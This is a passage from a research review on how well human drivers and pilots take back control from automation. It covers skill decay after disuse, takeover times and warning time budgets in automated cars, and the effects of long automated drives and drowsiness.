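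The division matters because one weak ability can make a takeover fail. Suppose a takeover needs all six abilities, each is good enough 95% of the time, and they fail independently. The takeover then succeeds in about 74% of cases. If the person's picture of the situation is good enough only half the time, the figure drops to 39%. Training that made hand-eye control perfect would raise it only to 41%. In practice the abilities are not independent, because a pilot who has to concentrate on holding altitude has less attention left for diagnosis.

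### Four months without practice

The classic evidence is *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, 1971). The researchers taught two groups to fly on instruments in a simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and retested both after four months. Both groups had forgotten a significant part of the procedures, enough to matter in practice. Their control of the aircraft declined much less. Some measures of control showed statistically detectable losses, but none was large enough to matter in practice.

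Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, adds details from a 1960 report by the same team. One group had 5 training trials and the other 10. Emergency procedures were among those that declined most, which is a problem because a standby pilot is there to perform them. The group with more training did better after the gap but needed more trials to regain its former level, although not more in proportion to its original training.

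Five or ten trials is far less practice than an airline career provides, so experienced pilots may forget less than the participants did. The participants also stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots keep working and watch the automation carry out many of the steps. Crews can read many procedures from a checklist, so forgetting them matters less when there is time to read.

US licensing rules reflect a similar distinction. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by visual reference, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which is more cognitively demanding, after only six months.

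A later experiment showed that control skill fades too, but more slowly. In *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a study for NASA, Sitterley and Berge (1972) trained 45 people to fly a simulated spacecraft from launch into orbit and to carry out emergency procedures. They then tested different groups after one to six months. Performance on the procedures was unacceptable after one month, and after four months it was more than ten times worse. Flight control stayed acceptable for two months, then worsened by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1, depending on the measure.

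The participants were relative novices, and each group had only five people, so the exact months are not very reliable. Other studies in Gawron's review found much longer retention. Fleishman and Parker reported in 1962 that people's skill at a complex tracking task, which required continuously correcting a moving display, did not decline until after the fourteenth month. In a 1973 study by Wilson, 15 naval aviators made simulated carrier landings. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those in current practice, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group.

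Airline pilots are closer to partial disuse of their skills than to complete disuse. Gawron describes a 1967 study in which Caines and Danoff compared military pilots who had flying duties with others who flew only to stay proficient, 176 pilots in all. The second group had more deficiencies, especially in tasks that required processing information quickly while handling the controls, a weakness that a test of either ability alone could miss.

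### What general research on forgetting adds

Most of this research comes from outside aviation. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), combined 178 results from studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. They expressed the loss of skill in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person performs about as well as someone who ranked 16th from the bottom out of 100 at the end of training.

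The average loss was close to zero within a day and, according to the paper's summary, reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. In the detailed results, the loss did not rise steadily with time. It averaged 1.52 for gaps of 8 to 14 days, 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, and 1.27 for gaps of more than a year, though only three results involved gaps that long. People do not regain a skill by going longer without practice, so the differences probably arise because researchers used different tasks for different gaps. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 across 111 results and no clear linear relationship with the length of disuse.

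*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) has far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers skills that involve movement, so "procedural" here includes steering as well as following a checklist. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

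These averages are evidence against the claim that physical skills simply last. They also suggest that a returning operator may act almost as quickly as before but less precisely, so a study that recorded only takeover time could miss the decline. Tatel (2023) warns in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that people can keep up their speed by accepting more errors.

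Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive ones, which fits the view that diagnosis fades faster than handling. But they also found that continuous tasks decayed more than tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, the opposite of what Mengelkoch and colleagues had found. Their "continuous" category included problem solving as well as tracking, and 85 of its 120 results came from cognitive tasks. Arthur and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may explain why their finding differed.

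In *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a literature review that preceded the spacecraft experiment, Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) called the idea that continuous and procedural tasks are two different kinds "without foundation". They thought people seem to retain continuous skills longer because each moment of the task leads naturally to the next, while the steps of many laboratory procedures follow no obvious order. If so, pilots might remember a cockpit procedure whose steps make sense to them longer than an arbitrary sequence of switches. The difference in how long pilots retain handling skills and procedures would then depend partly on how engineers design the procedures.

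**Amount of training.** Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues, which Tatel cites, found that it improved retention by a moderate 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but 83% of their results had no information about overlearning. Gardlin and Sitterley report that well-trained people lose about as much as others in absolute terms, but stay ahead because they start from a higher level. This advantage may not last. In one tracking experiment that Gawron describes, people who had practised for eight hours were no better after two years than people who had practised for one hour.

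Eight hours is still very little compared with the thousands that an experienced driver has spent at the wheel. These results support the idea that heavy practice protects a skill, but they cannot show how long a lifetime of driving would protect it.

People usually regain a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Gardlin and Sitterley found that participants typically needed fewer than half the original number of training trials, and in some cases recovered 75% of the loss within five minutes. This is encouraging for a pilot who can practise in a simulator before returning to work, but of little use to a driver who has 10 seconds to take over.

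How much skill people lose may also depend on how closely the situation resembles their training. In Arthur and colleagues' data, the average loss was 0.94 standard deviations when the retest matched the original training conditions and 2.07 when it did not. The second figure is based on only four results, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. An emergency very different from the training exercise could still expose a weakness that a routine check would miss.

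### Performance can fail while the skill is intact

Within a single journey, loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what it implies) is a more likely problem than forgetting. Endsley and Kiris studied this loss in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995).

Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices. The researchers varied how much control participants had, from making every decision themselves to leaving every decision to the system. Between these extremes, the system offered advice, asked for their agreement or let them veto its choice. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

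People who had been working with high levels of automation took longer to decide after it failed. They had taken in the basic information but understood less well what it meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the loss of understanding.

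This experiment shows why looking at the right things may not be enough. A driver could pass the gaze check in UN Regulation No. 157 without working out that the lorry in the next lane is about to pull out. However, the experiment concerned route decisions, so it does not show how many seconds a driver would lose in a motorway takeover.

### What each case predicts

The three cases agree that people sometimes take over badly. They differ over which changes should make takeovers worse and which remedies should help.

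| Change | Bainbridge's pessimistic case | The case for warned takeovers | The case for separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer journeys | Takeovers get worse as monitoring continues and the person's picture fades | Little change if the person is awake and the warning is long enough | The picture fades early and alertness later, while basic handling stays intact |
| Years without practice | Handling and knowledge both decline, and people who never worked by hand do worst | Little change for drivers who still drive by hand elsewhere | Procedures and diagnosis decline first, and well-learned handling later |
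| No warning | People miss many failures, especially when the automation has been reliable | Performance is much worse than with a warning | Success depends on whether the person was following events, and handling skill helps little |
| Renewed practice | It helps, but has to be regular and include unusual failures | Drivers need little beyond ordinary driving and practice with the takeover request | It restores mainly the abilities that people practise |

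The entries for Bainbridge extend her argument about process plants to drivers and pilots. The case for warned takeovers doesn't support a strong prediction about pilots, because it relies on a car that can keep driving and then stop.

Testing several abilities in the same person should be especially informative. If pilots with little recent practice fly accurately but fail to recognise a faulty instrument, that supports the case for separate abilities. If handling and diagnosis decline by similar amounts, Bainbridge's account is more plausible. Researchers should choose the measures before they see the results. Otherwise, they could explain any failure by naming whichever ability seems to have been missing.

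Studies of long journeys are most useful when they compare drivers who are equally awake. If alert drivers take over as well after two hours as after ten minutes, time away from the controls is probably not harmful in itself. If only sleepy drivers get worse, that would fit both the case for warned takeovers and the case for separate abilities. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test whether alert drivers who respond promptly to a warning also understand the traffic around them.

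Researchers could also test whether these abilities are separate by giving one group of pilots extra hand-flying and another group exercises in diagnosing faults, then testing both groups on both tasks. If each group improved mainly at what it had practised, that would be evidence that the abilities are separate. Sitterley and Berge found something similar with refresher training. Reviewing checklists and briefings largely restored performance on procedures, but flight control seemed to need some simulator practice.

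Some results would fit all three cases. A driver absorbed in a film will probably crash if the car fails to detect a stationary lorry and gives no warning. A rested driver who gets a minute's notice of a motorway exit will probably manage. Poor performance with a 5-second time budget is also ambiguous, because people may make bad standbys, the warning may have been too short, or the driver may not yet have rebuilt a picture of the traffic. Varying the time budget would help separate these explanations, but only if the researchers also measured what the driver understood.

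Career-long effects are harder still. No researcher can randomly assign some pilots to thirty years of hand-flying and others to thirty years of automation.

The dispute is also partly about acceptable risk, which experiments cannot settle. Two people could agree that 1 takeover in 1,000 ends in a collision because the driver misreads the traffic, yet disagree about whether a carmaker should sell the system.

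## How many seconds a driver needs to take over

The 7-second time budget common in takeover experiments seems to come in large part from a small study in a BMW driving simulator. *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared budgets of 5 and 7 seconds to find out how early a car must ask a driver who is not watching the road to take over.

### Five seconds against seven

In a simulator, an automated car drove 32 BMW employees at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request. To keep their eyes off the road, the participants did a visually demanding task on a screen, which half of them held in their hands. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash ahead. At the same moment, the simulator sounded a tone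 and showed an icon. Half of the participants had 5 seconds before they would reach the crashed vehicles, and the other half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

The analysis covered 28 of the 32 automated drives. Drivers given 5 seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27, compared with 3.10 and 3.65 for drivers given 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues report that the first input of either kind came after an average of 2.10 seconds in the 5-second group and 2.89 in the 7-second group. Drivers given 7 seconds therefore took about 0.8 seconds longer to act and had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

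The faster responses came with worse control. Drivers with 5 seconds braked more often and checked their mirrors and over their shoulders less. Three of the 15 stopped completely and unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues suggest that drivers brake when they have too little time, or know too little about the traffic, to choose a better response. Braking gives them more time to decide. Skipping the mirror check also saves time, but the driver then may not know whether the next lane is free. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder, so drivers in either group could have hit a vehicle in their blind spot.

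The study gives only weak evidence that 7 seconds is enough, though it is often read as support for that figure. Among drivers taking over from automation, each driver's highest acceleration from braking or swerving averaged 6.8 metres per second squared with the 5-second budget and 5.7 with the 7-second budget, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who had been driving manually all along averaged only 2.9 and 1.8 in the matching conditions. Seven seconds was the longer of the two budgets, and drivers who had it still handled the car much more roughly than the manual drivers. Only five manual drivers remained in the 5-second comparison, and the participants' average age was under 28.

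### What makes a takeover faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies reported 520 average takeover times, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In one of the fastest cases, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown. The meta-analysis counted a button press as a takeover, as well as steering or braking, so some of these times may end before the driver deliberately controlled the car.

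To isolate causes, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments. The table shows the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | six or more |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | six or more |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | six or more |
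| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | five or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | five or fewer |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | five or fewer |
| Takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | five or fewer |

The last four rows are less certain because they each draw on five studies or fewer. With so few, the researchers' test could not have given a statistically significant result even if every study had found an effect in the same direction.

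Experiments differ in several respects at once, so Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Its reference case is a Level 3 driver doing a hands-free visual task who hears an urgent request and has no other traffic to consider. The model predicts an average of 2.15 seconds for this driver. Holding a device raises the prediction to 2.71 seconds, nearby traffic raises it to 2.58, and low urgency raises it to 3.43. The effects multiply, so a driver who is holding a phone in traffic would take longer still:

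2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

**Devices and warnings.** Much of the delay from a handheld device comes from moving the arms back to the driving position. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, this took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest that a mounted screen could be safer. A driver watching a film can easily miss a warning icon, which supports the requirement in UN Regulation No. 157 for a sound or a vibration.

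Once a warning includes one of these, refining it further saves little time. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took over 2.23 seconds after a sound and 1.95 seconds after a combined sound, visual signal and vibration. Zhang and colleagues therefore think preparing and training drivers deserves more effort than inventing new warnings.

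People responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds includes many such repeat takeovers, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Many participants knew what a request sounded like and expected another one soon. The owner of a Level 3 car might go months before the first urgent request, so the mean probably underestimates how long a real first takeover would take. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a study of 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, also found that takeovers became quicker with experience.

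Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, even though some of the experiments compared groups with average ages of about 20 and 70. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Individual studies disagree. Liang and colleagues list one experiment in which older drivers took 4.33 seconds to respond after reading and younger drivers took 3.61 seconds, and another that found no significant difference.

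### Drivers take longer when they have longer

In these comparisons, the time budget had a larger effect than any other lasting feature of the takeover except a purely visual warning. A later deadline doesn't make drivers physically slower, so the extra time they take must come partly from what they choose to do. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Heikki Summala drew in 2000 from research on braking in ordinary driving: drivers differ in both their ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. Someone with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel.

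The extra delay has limits. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h. The average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. Drivers took only about 1 second longer with the 15-second budget than with the 3-second one.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, gave drivers no deadline for taking control. They argued that researchers had concentrated on emergencies and neglected routine takeovers, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit. Twenty-six people drove in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), once while monitoring the automation and once while reading a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to take control or hand it back.

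Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), reports the experiment in full. Participants were told to take over only when they felt safe doing so. They took a median of 4.57 seconds when they had been monitoring and 6.06 seconds when they had been reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. These times end when the driver switched the car to manual mode, so they do not measure quite the same thing as the time to a first deliberate steering or braking input.

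The participants expected the requests, which came every minute or so, so surprise is unlikely to explain the slow responses. The longest time, 25.75 seconds, came from the condition in which drivers had nothing to read. That driver probably could have taken over much sooner but saw no reason to. Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median, but this doesn't necessarily mean that drivers were less able to take over. Eriksson notes that they had to put the magazine down, and that some may have waited until they had turned their attention back to the road.

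Experiencing an emergency may also change how quickly drivers respond later. Eriksson's review of 25 earlier papers includes a 2016 study by Payre and colleagues in which drivers had 30 seconds for two of the takeovers and 2 seconds for an emergency. They took 8.7 seconds in one of the 30-second takeovers and 6.8 seconds in the other, which followed the emergency. Practice could explain some of this improvement. In the emergency itself, drivers took an average of 4.3 seconds, more than twice the time available.

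Experiments with urgent takeovers come closer to measuring how fast people can act, but they record hurried driving, while experiments without a deadline record the pace people prefer. A designer planning for a motorway exit needs to know the preferred pace, and a response after 25 seconds does no harm if the car has allowed a minute. For a sudden fault, how fast people can act matters more. Eriksson and Stanton's results therefore don't show that drivers need 26 seconds, nor does the meta-analysis show that 2.72 seconds is enough. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because drivers respond fastest when a hazard is close.

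### How much time to add

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long a particular driver will take in the current situation, rather than give everyone the same number of seconds. It would then add a takeover buffer to allow for prediction errors and spare the driver from rushing.

One estimate of a reasonable buffer comes from ten studies that both reported takeover times and suggested a sufficient time budget. The takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds. Subtracting each study's typical takeover time from its suggested budget gave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. On these figures, the time before the driver acts is less than a third of a sufficient budget, and most of the rest is for carrying out the manoeuvre without haste.

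The 6-second average is only a rough guide. The ten buffers range from about 3.9 to 11.9 seconds, and the largest comes from the experiment by Wu and colleagues, which suggested a budget of 15 seconds. Without that study, the average falls to about 5.3 seconds. In eight of the ten studies, the suggested budget was at or above the longest one tested, so those experiments could not show whether more time would have helped. Another 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues directly tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate.

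Liang and colleagues also argue that a budget can be too long. In their account, takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, then peak and gradually get worse. A driver who sees no reason for an early request might ignore it as a false alarm. A very long handover could also be inefficient and annoying.

This part of the argument has less evidence. The curve is a sketch that still needs testing, and the outcome it describes combines safety with comfort and satisfaction. The paper predicts that safety will stay high after the peak, so the decline is mostly in comfort and satisfaction. The studies it cites also suggest different peaks. Wan and Wu tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds in 2018 and considered 10 seconds acceptable, while older people in a 2020 study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. A screen showing the reason for the request and the distance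 left might keep an early warning from looking like a false alarm.

The right takeover time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker concluded in 2022 that 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. An adaptive system would therefore have to consider both the driver and the road. It could use eye-tracking cameras, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, and data on the surrounding traffic.

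### What an average hides

Takeover times are skewed, because nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second but a few people take several times as long as the average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that most research reports means, although Eriksson and Stanton had called for full distributions. It also cites a review that found evidence-accumulation models the most promising explanation of how drivers respond. In these models, a person gathers information until they have enough to act on, which usually happens quickly but occasionally takes much longer.

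A lognormal distribution is a simple way to represent this pattern. The logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so taking twice the median time is as common as taking half of it. Suppose the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. These values are chosen for illustration and do not come from a fit to any group of drivers. They give a mean of 2.83 seconds, close to the one in the meta-analysis. The share of drivers slower than a time *t* is:

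1 − Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 2.5) ÷ 0.5)

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 7 seconds, the value in the outer brackets is 2.06, so about 2% of drivers are slower, or roughly 19,700 in a million takeovers. For 10 seconds, it is 2.77, so about 0.3% are slower, or roughly 2,800 in a million.

The next table shows how much these numbers depend on the assumptions. In the fourth row, the median is 26% longer, which is the effect of a handheld device in the model by Zhang and colleagues.

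| Illustrative assumption | Slower than 7 s, per million | Slower than 10 s, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Median 2.5 s, log standard deviation 0.5 | 19,700 | 2,800 |
| Same median, log standard deviation 0.4 | 5,000 | 260 |
| Same median, log standard deviation 0.6 | 43,100 | 10,400 |
| Median 3.15 s, log standard deviation 0.5 | 55,100 | 10,400 |
| Ordinary bell curve with the mean and spread of the first row | 2,900 | 1 |

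A designer who assumed an ordinary bell curve would expect 1 driver per million to need more than 10 seconds, instead of 2,800 per million. Adding about 0.65 seconds to the median, which might look minor in an experiment, nearly quadruples the number of drivers who need more than 10 seconds. A slightly wider spread has the same effect without changing the median. In the meta-analysis, conditions with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread.

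A response just inside the budget can still be too late. If avoiding an obstacle takes 4 seconds after the first input, a driver with a 7-second budget has to act within 3 seconds. In the first illustrative distribution, about 36% of drivers would respond later than that. With a budget of 8.65 seconds, the sum of the two averages from Liang and colleagues, about 11% would still have less than 4 seconds left. Adding a buffer to an average takeover time therefore protects slow drivers less than average ones. The percentages are not collision rates, because a car approved under UN Regulation No. 157 must itself be able to stop for a blocked lane.

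Real data are particularly poor for slow responses. An experiment in which the car hits the obstacle after 5 seconds can't record a takeover time of 8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies excluded people who never responded from their averages, which made the averages too short. A lognormal curve doesn't represent such people well either. If 1 driver in 1,000 were asleep and did not wake in time, that would add about 1,000 failures per million requests, however quickly everyone else responded. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues caution against using their meta-analysis to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time budget for everyone.

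### Who responds slowly

How often drivers look at the road before a takeover request gives some indication of how they will respond. In an experiment at Daimler, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf recorded where 89 people looked while doing a visual task during automated driving (*What determines the take-over time?*, 2015). After two easy takeovers, they faced an emergency in which a broken-down vehicle blocked their lane and other cars filled the next one. Drivers who had rarely looked at the road got their hands and feet ready just as quickly as the others, but they reacted late and more often inappropriately.

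Zeeb and colleagues conclude that takeover time depends more on thinking than on movement. The large effect of handheld devices in the meta-analysis could still be compatible with this conclusion, because the two findings come from different comparisons. Zeeb and colleagues compared drivers who looked at the road more or less often, while the device studies varied what drivers held. Movement could cause much of the delay from holding a tablet, even if attention explains why one driver is slower than another.

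*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates the stages further. It found that drivers who knew more about the situation were quicker to look up and to switch the car to manual mode. The timing of the first conscious control input depended mainly on how much attention a driver had left for the takeover, with less attention leading to later action. Knowing more about the situation explained little of the remaining difference. The drivers found to be slow could therefore differ between a study that timed a button press and one that timed steering.

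Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, looked for lasting differences between people. They gave participants aged 20 to 60 a series of mental tests and then a difficult takeover in a simulator. Participants read a text for about 6 minutes while the car drove at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary one, with 8 seconds left before impact. Two faster cars were approaching in the only other lane, and the first entered the blind spot after 3 seconds, so a driver who looked in the mirror too late could miss it.

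Fifty of the 113 drivers in the analysis collided, mostly with the first fast car. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass, and 22 merged between them. The researchers had chosen a scenario that would divide people fairly evenly, so the collision rate is not an estimate of how often drivers crash on real roads. They also excluded some people who lost control or failed to respond.

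Drivers with better memory for positions, better hand-eye coordination and a higher annual mileage were more likely to succeed. The final model did not include age. People who were better at suppressing distractions and impulses did worse, possibly because they concentrated so hard on the text that they struggled to switch to driving. The model classified about 71% of drivers correctly. Predicting that everyone would succeed would have been right 56% of the time, so the tests helped, but not enough to decide who could safely use a Level 3 car. Schnebelen and colleagues measured collisions, not takeover times, so some of the unsuccessful drivers may have acted quickly but chosen the wrong manoeuvre.

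Tracking a driver's pupils and eye movements may help a car predict how quickly they will respond to a takeover request. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 42 people in a simulator at 100 km/h, giving them 5 seconds to take over. The participants watched videos, or read news and sent messages, until the car asked them to press a "takeover" button. The researchers combined pupil size and two measures of eye movement from the 5 seconds before the request into one score, which helped a machine-learning model predict how fast people would press the button. The kind of task made no significant difference to their response time.

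The model was right in 82% of its test cases, but there were only about 22 of them. The 27 people with usable data each contributed four trials, and the random split probably put trials from the same person in both the training and the test data. The model may therefore have partly learned which individuals were slow, information a car would not have about a new driver. The score also needs data from the last 5 seconds before a request, so the car would identify a slow driver only when the request was already due. If the reason for the request were an obstacle ahead, the car could then give that driver more time only by slowing down.

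## Whether longer automated journeys make takeovers worse

Drivers seem to take over somewhat more slowly after an hour of automated driving than after a few minutes, but results are mixed on whether they also control the car less well. Most researchers have used short drives for practical reasons, even though conditional automation would be most useful on long ones. The few experiments with longer drives are small and differ in what the drivers were doing and what they had to avoid.

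### From five minutes to an hour

The clearest signs that longer automated journeys make takeovers worse come from *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019). Thirty people watched a film of their choice in a moving simulator while the car drove itself for 10 minutes, then for an hour, then for another 10 minutes, with a takeover request at the end of each period. After the hour, people were drowsier, reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply than after a shorter period.

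The same people did all three drives, so differences between individuals can't explain the result. Everyone did the drives in the same order, with the hour-long drive second. Practice should have made the second takeover easier than the first. But practice could also have helped in the last short drive, which would make the hour-long drive look worse by comparison.

Bourrelly and colleagues recommend several short periods of automation instead of one long one. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because no participant had an hour of automation split into shorter periods, such as six of 10 minutes.

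*Getting back in the loop* (Portron, Perrotte and colleagues, 2024) tested whether takeovers get steadily worse with time. The researchers recruited 52 students, according to the abstract, although the four groups add up to 51. Each group watched the film *Aquaman* while a simulated car drove itself at 113 km/h for 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes. The car ahead then braked to 33 km/h, and the driver had 8.3 seconds to avoid it. Automatic braking was switched off, so a driver who did nothing would crash. After a 10-minute break, everyone repeated the drive for the same length of time.

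The table shows the results, with the number of crashes worked out from the percentages in the paper.

| Time under automation | People | Average takeover time, first drive | Crashes, first drive | Crashes, second drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13 | 3.21 s | 2 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 13 | 3.47 s | 0 | 0 |
| 45 minutes | 13 | 4.07 s | 3 | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 12 | 4.51 s | 1 | 2 |

Takeover time rose steadily with drive length across the four groups, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the two shorter drives and the two longer ones, the averages were 3.35 and 4.33 seconds, a significant difference. They pooled the groups after seeing the trend, which makes the result less convincing than a comparison planned in advance. Timing stopped when the driver pressed either pedal to switch off the automation, so the takeover times don't quite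 measure the first deliberate response to the hazard, and they leave out everyone who crashed.

Crashes didn't rise steadily with duration. The 15-minute group had none, and the 45-minute group had more than the 60-minute group. If every drive had the same 14% chance of a crash, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one of the four groups would have no crashes in either drive. The numbers are too small to show that 15 minutes is a particularly safe length.

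On the second drive, people's handling of the car changed more than how quickly they took over. Their hardest braking fell from an average of 7.6 to 5.4 metres per second squared, and they finished changing lanes about 4 seconds sooner. Having already done one such takeover therefore made a clearer difference to control than an extra 40 or 50 minutes of automation.

### Drives of a few minutes and of two hours

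Two experiments with shorter drives found little effect. Feldhütter and colleagues compared 5 minutes of automated driving with 20 in a 2017 simulator study. According to Portron and colleagues, drivers responded about 0.1 seconds more slowly on average after 20 minutes, but they braked and swerved no harder and came no closer to a collision.

*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a real car on a test track near Gothenburg. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A person in the back seat, whom the researchers had introduced as a safety driver, was actually controlling the car. After either 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car prompted the participant to take over with a tone, a tug on the seat belt and a message. About 5 to 7 seconds later, the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed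 a zone of traffic cones that the participant had to steer through.

Nobody crashed. People took over in 2.91 seconds on average after the short period and 3.53 seconds after the long one. However, four people failed at their first attempt after the long period because they clicked the two steering-wheel buttons instead of holding them down for 0.6 seconds. Without those four, the average after the long period was 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay more to the buttons than to fatigue. They suggest that people had longer to become absorbed in the game during the 14 minutes, and so reverted to the quick click that existing cruise controls require.

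After taking over, people drove slightly faster, and accelerated and turned a little more sharply, than when they had driven manually throughout. They started steering no later than in manual driving, and on average slightly earlier. However, they had practised the cone zone beforehand and had usually taken over before it came into view. The results are therefore reassuring about a low-speed takeover with early notice, but provide little evidence about a sudden hazard on a motorway.

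The main evidence on much longer drives is *From partial and high automation to manual driving* (Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues, 2018). Sixty-four people spent one or two hours in a moving simulator and could use their own smartphones, which they readily did. Some had supervised automation, which warned them if they took both hands off the wheel for several seconds. The others had a more automated system that let them drive hands-free throughout. At the end, the car ahead braked suddenly. Drivers with supervised automation got no takeover request, while the others got 8 seconds' notice and had just taken over when the car braked.

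The length of the drive made no difference with either system. But because the shortest drive lasted an hour, the experiment could not detect a decline that happened in the first 45 minutes and then levelled off.

| Experiment | Time under automation | Task and hazard | Time budget | Effect of a longer drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldhütter and colleagues | 5 or 20 min | Simulator, hazard at motorway speed | About 6 s | Slightly slower response, similar control |
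| Bourrelly and colleagues | 10 or 60 min | Film, hazard to steer around | About 10 s | Slower response, sharper swerving, more drowsiness |
| Portron and colleagues | 5, 15, 45 or 60 min | Film, car ahead brakes hard | 8.3 s | Slower response above 30 min, no steady change in crashes |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | 4.5 or 14 min | Tablet game, cones on a test track | 9–11 s | Slower switch to manual, mostly from failed button presses |
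| Naujoks and colleagues | 1 or 2 h | Own smartphone, car ahead brakes hard | 8 s, or no request under supervised automation | None found |

Most of these results would fit a pattern in which takeovers may change little in the first 20 minutes, slow down somewhere between 20 minutes and an hour, and then stay much the same. Another simulator experiment cited by Pipkorn and colleagues also fits, since drivers controlled the car worse after 50 minutes than after 25. But nobody has tested the whole range in one large experiment, and the studies differ in so many other ways that the apparent pattern could easily be an accident.

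The delays are small compared with the differences between individual drivers. A slowdown of 1 second, about what Portron and colleagues found, adds 31 metres of travel at 113 km/h. The delay matters most for drivers who are already slow. On the earlier illustrative lognormal curve, raising the median from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds would increase the share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds from about 0.3% to 1.8%.

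### Time itself or drowsiness

People usually become drowsier as an automated drive goes on, so an experiment that varies only the length of the drive can't show whether the length itself or the drowsiness causes a bad takeover. Bourrelly and colleagues found both more drowsiness and worse takeovers after an hour of automated driving. The drowsiness may have made the takeovers worse, or the long spell without driving may have caused each separately.

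Portron and colleagues had an observer watch video of each participant and rate their drowsiness every minute, from alert to extremely drowsy. Drowsiness rose steadily with time, but the 60-minute group did not have the most crashes, so drowsiness was probably not the main cause. Takeover times did increase as drowsiness rose, so sleepiness may have slowed people's responses while another factor determined whether they crashed.

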